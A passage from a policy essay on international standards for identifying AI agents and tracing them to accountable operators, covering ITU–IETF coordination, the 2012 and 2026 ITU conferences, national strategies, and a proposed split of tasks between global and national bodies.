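The Next Web (2026) expects companies to set their own standards before the group finishes, and points out that the ITU can't enforce its recommendations. Both points are fair, but the companies have mostly standardised how agents communicate, and they have less reason to agree on how a stranger can hold a company responsible. The group could still be useful, even if it is slow, if it worked on that second problem.

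### Asking the IETF for a map

Study Group 17 knows that its work overlaps with the IETF's. In its June letter, it asked the IETF's leaders, who know their own groups best, to compare the two organisations' work in a table. It also asked them to help agree on a common "identity stack" for people and agents, starting from an ITU draft on terminology and design, and to suggest ways to align the two leaderships. The deadline was 31 August. In an earlier letter, ITU-T Study Group 17 (2025) had asked for feedback on its AI security work by 1 December that year.

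The ITU's log dates the IETF's answer to 1 September. The ITU's copy, *LS/i/r on Agentic AI, prior and after the SG17 5th plenary* (2026), is open only to certain ITU account holders, and the log doesn't show whether the IETF agreed to make the table.

Even a friendly answer from the IETF would commit it to very little. *Handling of Liaison Statements* (Kuehlewind, 2025) explains that an IETF position requires rough consensus in the community and that silence doesn't mean agreement. The IETF's leaders therefore can't promise that its engineers will adopt the ITU's identity stack.

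The ITU could also start the table itself. Krishnan (2025) notes in *IAB Liaison Management* that anyone can read the IETF's working documents without a formal relationship. A first version could list OAuth for delegation, WIMSE for identifying running programs, Web Bot Auth for signed requests and DAWN for discovery, then mark which of the 25 items overlap with them. IETF engineers would probably find it easier to correct a draft than to write one for another organisation. They should correct it publicly, since duplicate standards would burden many companies that belong to neither body.

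### Dubai, 2012

The two sides have been cautious about each other since at least December 2012, when governments met in Dubai to revise the International Telecommunication Regulations, a 1988 treaty on how telephone companies connect and charge for international traffic.

Russia, China and several Arab states had circulated a proposal that would have given governments equal rights to manage the internet, including its names and numbers. They withdrew it, but the final package included an article on unsolicited bulk messages (spam) and a non-binding resolution encouraging governments to discuss internet policy at the ITU. Opponents feared that governments would use the article to justify filtering what people wrote, and that the resolution would give the ITU a growing role. Supporters replied that the treaty expressly excluded content and that spam was costly for poorer countries with expensive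 connections.

Of the 144 countries entitled to sign, 89 did. Among the countries in the merchant's case, Brazil and Singapore signed, while Ireland, Japan and the United States refused. The countries that refused stayed with the 1988 text, so there are now two versions of the same treaty.

On agents, the signatories would probably argue that governments have to protect people from foreign software, and that a few US companies and a non-profit in California shouldn't decide which registries count. Those that refused to sign would reply that a government could use agent numbers for censorship, and that diplomats who meet every few years can't keep up with software that changes every month.

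Each side is right about a different task. Engineers can agree on a signature format without diplomats, and would probably do it better, but no protocol can force a US company to identify its Brazilian customer to a Japanese court. Political disputes can also affect a registry that governments don't run, as the years that AFRINIC, Africa's regional internet registry, has spent in the Mauritian courts show.

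### Doha, 2026

The argument resumed in Doha from 9 to 27 November 2026 at the Plenipotentiary Conference, the ITU's highest decision-making meeting. Governments brought proposals on how to review the telecommunication treaty, according to CircleID's *ITU Meeting in Doha to Consider Proposals Affecting Global Internet Governance*.

The United States proposed changing the ITU's 2022 resolution on AI. CircleID's *Maintaining the ITU “Artificial Intelligence” Resolution* reports that the US text replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", removed references to shared concerns and barred ITU work that supports AI governance, regulation or ethics. The last change could have affected agents most. It might have let the ITU work on a signature format but stopped it from recommending who must answer a trace request.

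Gibson (2026), in *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies*, reports that 179 member states took part in the conference, which reached consensus on its priorities, including AI. CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards* reports that governments agreed to advance AI standards, while the ITU's closing announcement left questions about its role in internet governance unresolved. In early December, it was still unconfirmed whether any of the US wording had survived or whether the conference had decided anything specific about agents.

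### Four strategies

**The United States** wants industry to write the standards and American organisations to lead. In February 2026 NIST launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative, whose stated aims include US leadership in international standards bodies. It also supports open-source agent protocols and research on agent security and identity. NIST has received more than 600 responses to its paper on agent identity. The usual next steps for such a project are to choose the cases to test and recruit companies whose products the laboratory can use. The project page now uses the term "SI agents", where SI stands for super intelligence.

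The United States made only one of the 221 contributions to a study group it leads, but it may be choosing to work in other forums. American companies started both MCP and A2A, and many of their engineers take part in the IETF. If those protocols are widely adopted, it will matter little who wrote the ITU's documents. The risk is in countries where a ministry or a state telephone company picks the standards, because it may choose ITU texts that Americans did not help draft.

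China works through several forums at once, promoting GB/Z 185 through ASEAN while its companies write ITU texts and IETF drafts. This is sensible for a country that expects opposition, since a design rejected in one forum can still be adopted in another. Foreign companies might welcome a well-documented standard with a working registry, but they will want to know whether a Chinese agency could suspend their codes.

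**The European Union** defends the "multistakeholder" model, in which companies, engineers and civil society share decisions with governments. Ministers approved this position in June 2026 in the Council of the EU's *EU Lines to Take in view of the ITU Plenipotentiary Conference 2026* (2026), which also calls for an open and interoperable internet. France's role as host in Paris is consistent with this position because the Focus Group is voluntary and open to non-members. The EU is stricter in its own market, where it can require companies to accept its identity wallet. Its rules could spread abroad if foreign companies decide that one system for all customers is cheaper than two.

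**Singapore** has mostly chosen guidance. In January 2026 its government published a voluntary framework for agents, under which organisations should manage agents' identities and keep people accountable for the agents. The exchange it convened in May made "traceable identity" a principle without choosing a technology. A small trading country gains little from forcing its companies to pick a side, and would gain more if the Singapore company's one number worked in Tokyo, Shanghai and Chicago.

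### What has to be the same everywhere

These strategies conflict less if countries separate the tasks that fail without a single answer from those that don't.

| Task | How much agreement it needs | Suitable body |
|---|---|---|
| Unique prefixes for registries | One global answer | ISO's country codes, plus a short shared list |
| Format of signatures and delegation tokens | One global answer, or formats that software can convert | IETF |
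| Meaning of "operator", "principal" and "instance" | One global answer | ITU-T and ISO/IEC, using terms the IETF accepts |
| Checks on who an operator is | Mutual recognition | Governments, with outside auditors |
| Trace requests | Mutual recognition | Governments, by treaty where needed |
| Liability, insurance and who must register | Can differ | National lawmakers |
| Privacy of individuals | Can differ, above an agreed minimum | National lawmakers |
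| Search and ranking of agents | Can differ | Companies |

Agent registries should take their country prefixes from ISO's existing list of two-letter codes, which the internet also uses for endings such as .sg. The SG in SG-4821-0057 matches Singapore's code on that list. The internet's early administrators adopted the list so that they wouldn't have to decide what counts as a country. The choice of list still matters for some places. Taiwan, for example, has its own ISO code but uses call signs from China's series in the ITU's table.

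The shared list would say which registry has authority over each prefix. Governments could nominate their own registries, and the registries could run the list under a contract that prevents any single member from removing another. An ITU treaty could do this too, but it would take years, and any other dispute between governments could delay it.

Under mutual recognition, Japan, for example, would accept Singapore's check of a company without repeating it. If each pair of the 194 ITU member states made its own agreement, they would need 18,721 agreements. A better method is to publish a few levels of checking, have auditors test each registry and let every country decide which levels to accept. ISO/IEC could write the levels. ITU-T Study Group 17's *LS on the SG17 Agentic AI security and trust standardization programme* (2026) already invites two ISO/IEC committees to the study group's Focus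 Group.

Passports already work in a similar way. The UN's aviation agency sets the format and runs a directory of the keys that countries use to sign passport chips, but each country decides whom to admit.

The other rules can stay national. Japan could hold the nearest operator liable while Brazil holds whoever was at fault liable, and a merchant's lawyer would have to know both rules, as in any other foreign sale. The main danger is that a national rule undermines a shared one. If a country's privacy law let operators reuse agents' ID numbers after a week, foreign merchants could not rely on them, so the global agreement has to set how long a number stays unique.

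### The US–China incident channel

Relations between the United States and China are a hard test for this division. After a summit in September 2026, the US government announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios.

Suppose agents run by a US company flood a Chinese port's booking system. Chinese officials could send their US counterparts the operator's number, the instance numbers, the times and a few signed requests. The US officials could check the signatures without trusting any Chinese registry, look up the operator in their own registry and have the company stop the instances. They wouldn't need to give China the company's name. This requires the global tasks in the table but no mutual recognition, which helps because these two governments are unlikely to agree on trace requests soon.

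The two countries can use different codes. If Chinese operators use GB/Z 185 and US operators use a code built on IETF standards, software can convert one to the other as long as both always contain an operator number and an instance number. Both numbers are optional in the draft Agent Identity Code, so an agreement to make them compulsory would be a modest first result for the dialogue. Neither government would have to change its position on the ITU, liability or privacy.

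Other incidents would be harder to handle. If the agents had no identifiers, officials would have only IP addresses and the names of hosting companies. If a government ran the agents itself, it would have no reason to answer honestly. A government might also not answer at all. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The two governments should therefore agree in advance on what happens if one doesn't reply. For example, after two hours without a reply, the harmed country could block the operator's number for a day without the other treating this as an escalation.

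Officials would not use such a channel for $20,000 of spare parts, so it would not help a merchant whose wrong orders came from a company in Shenzhen.
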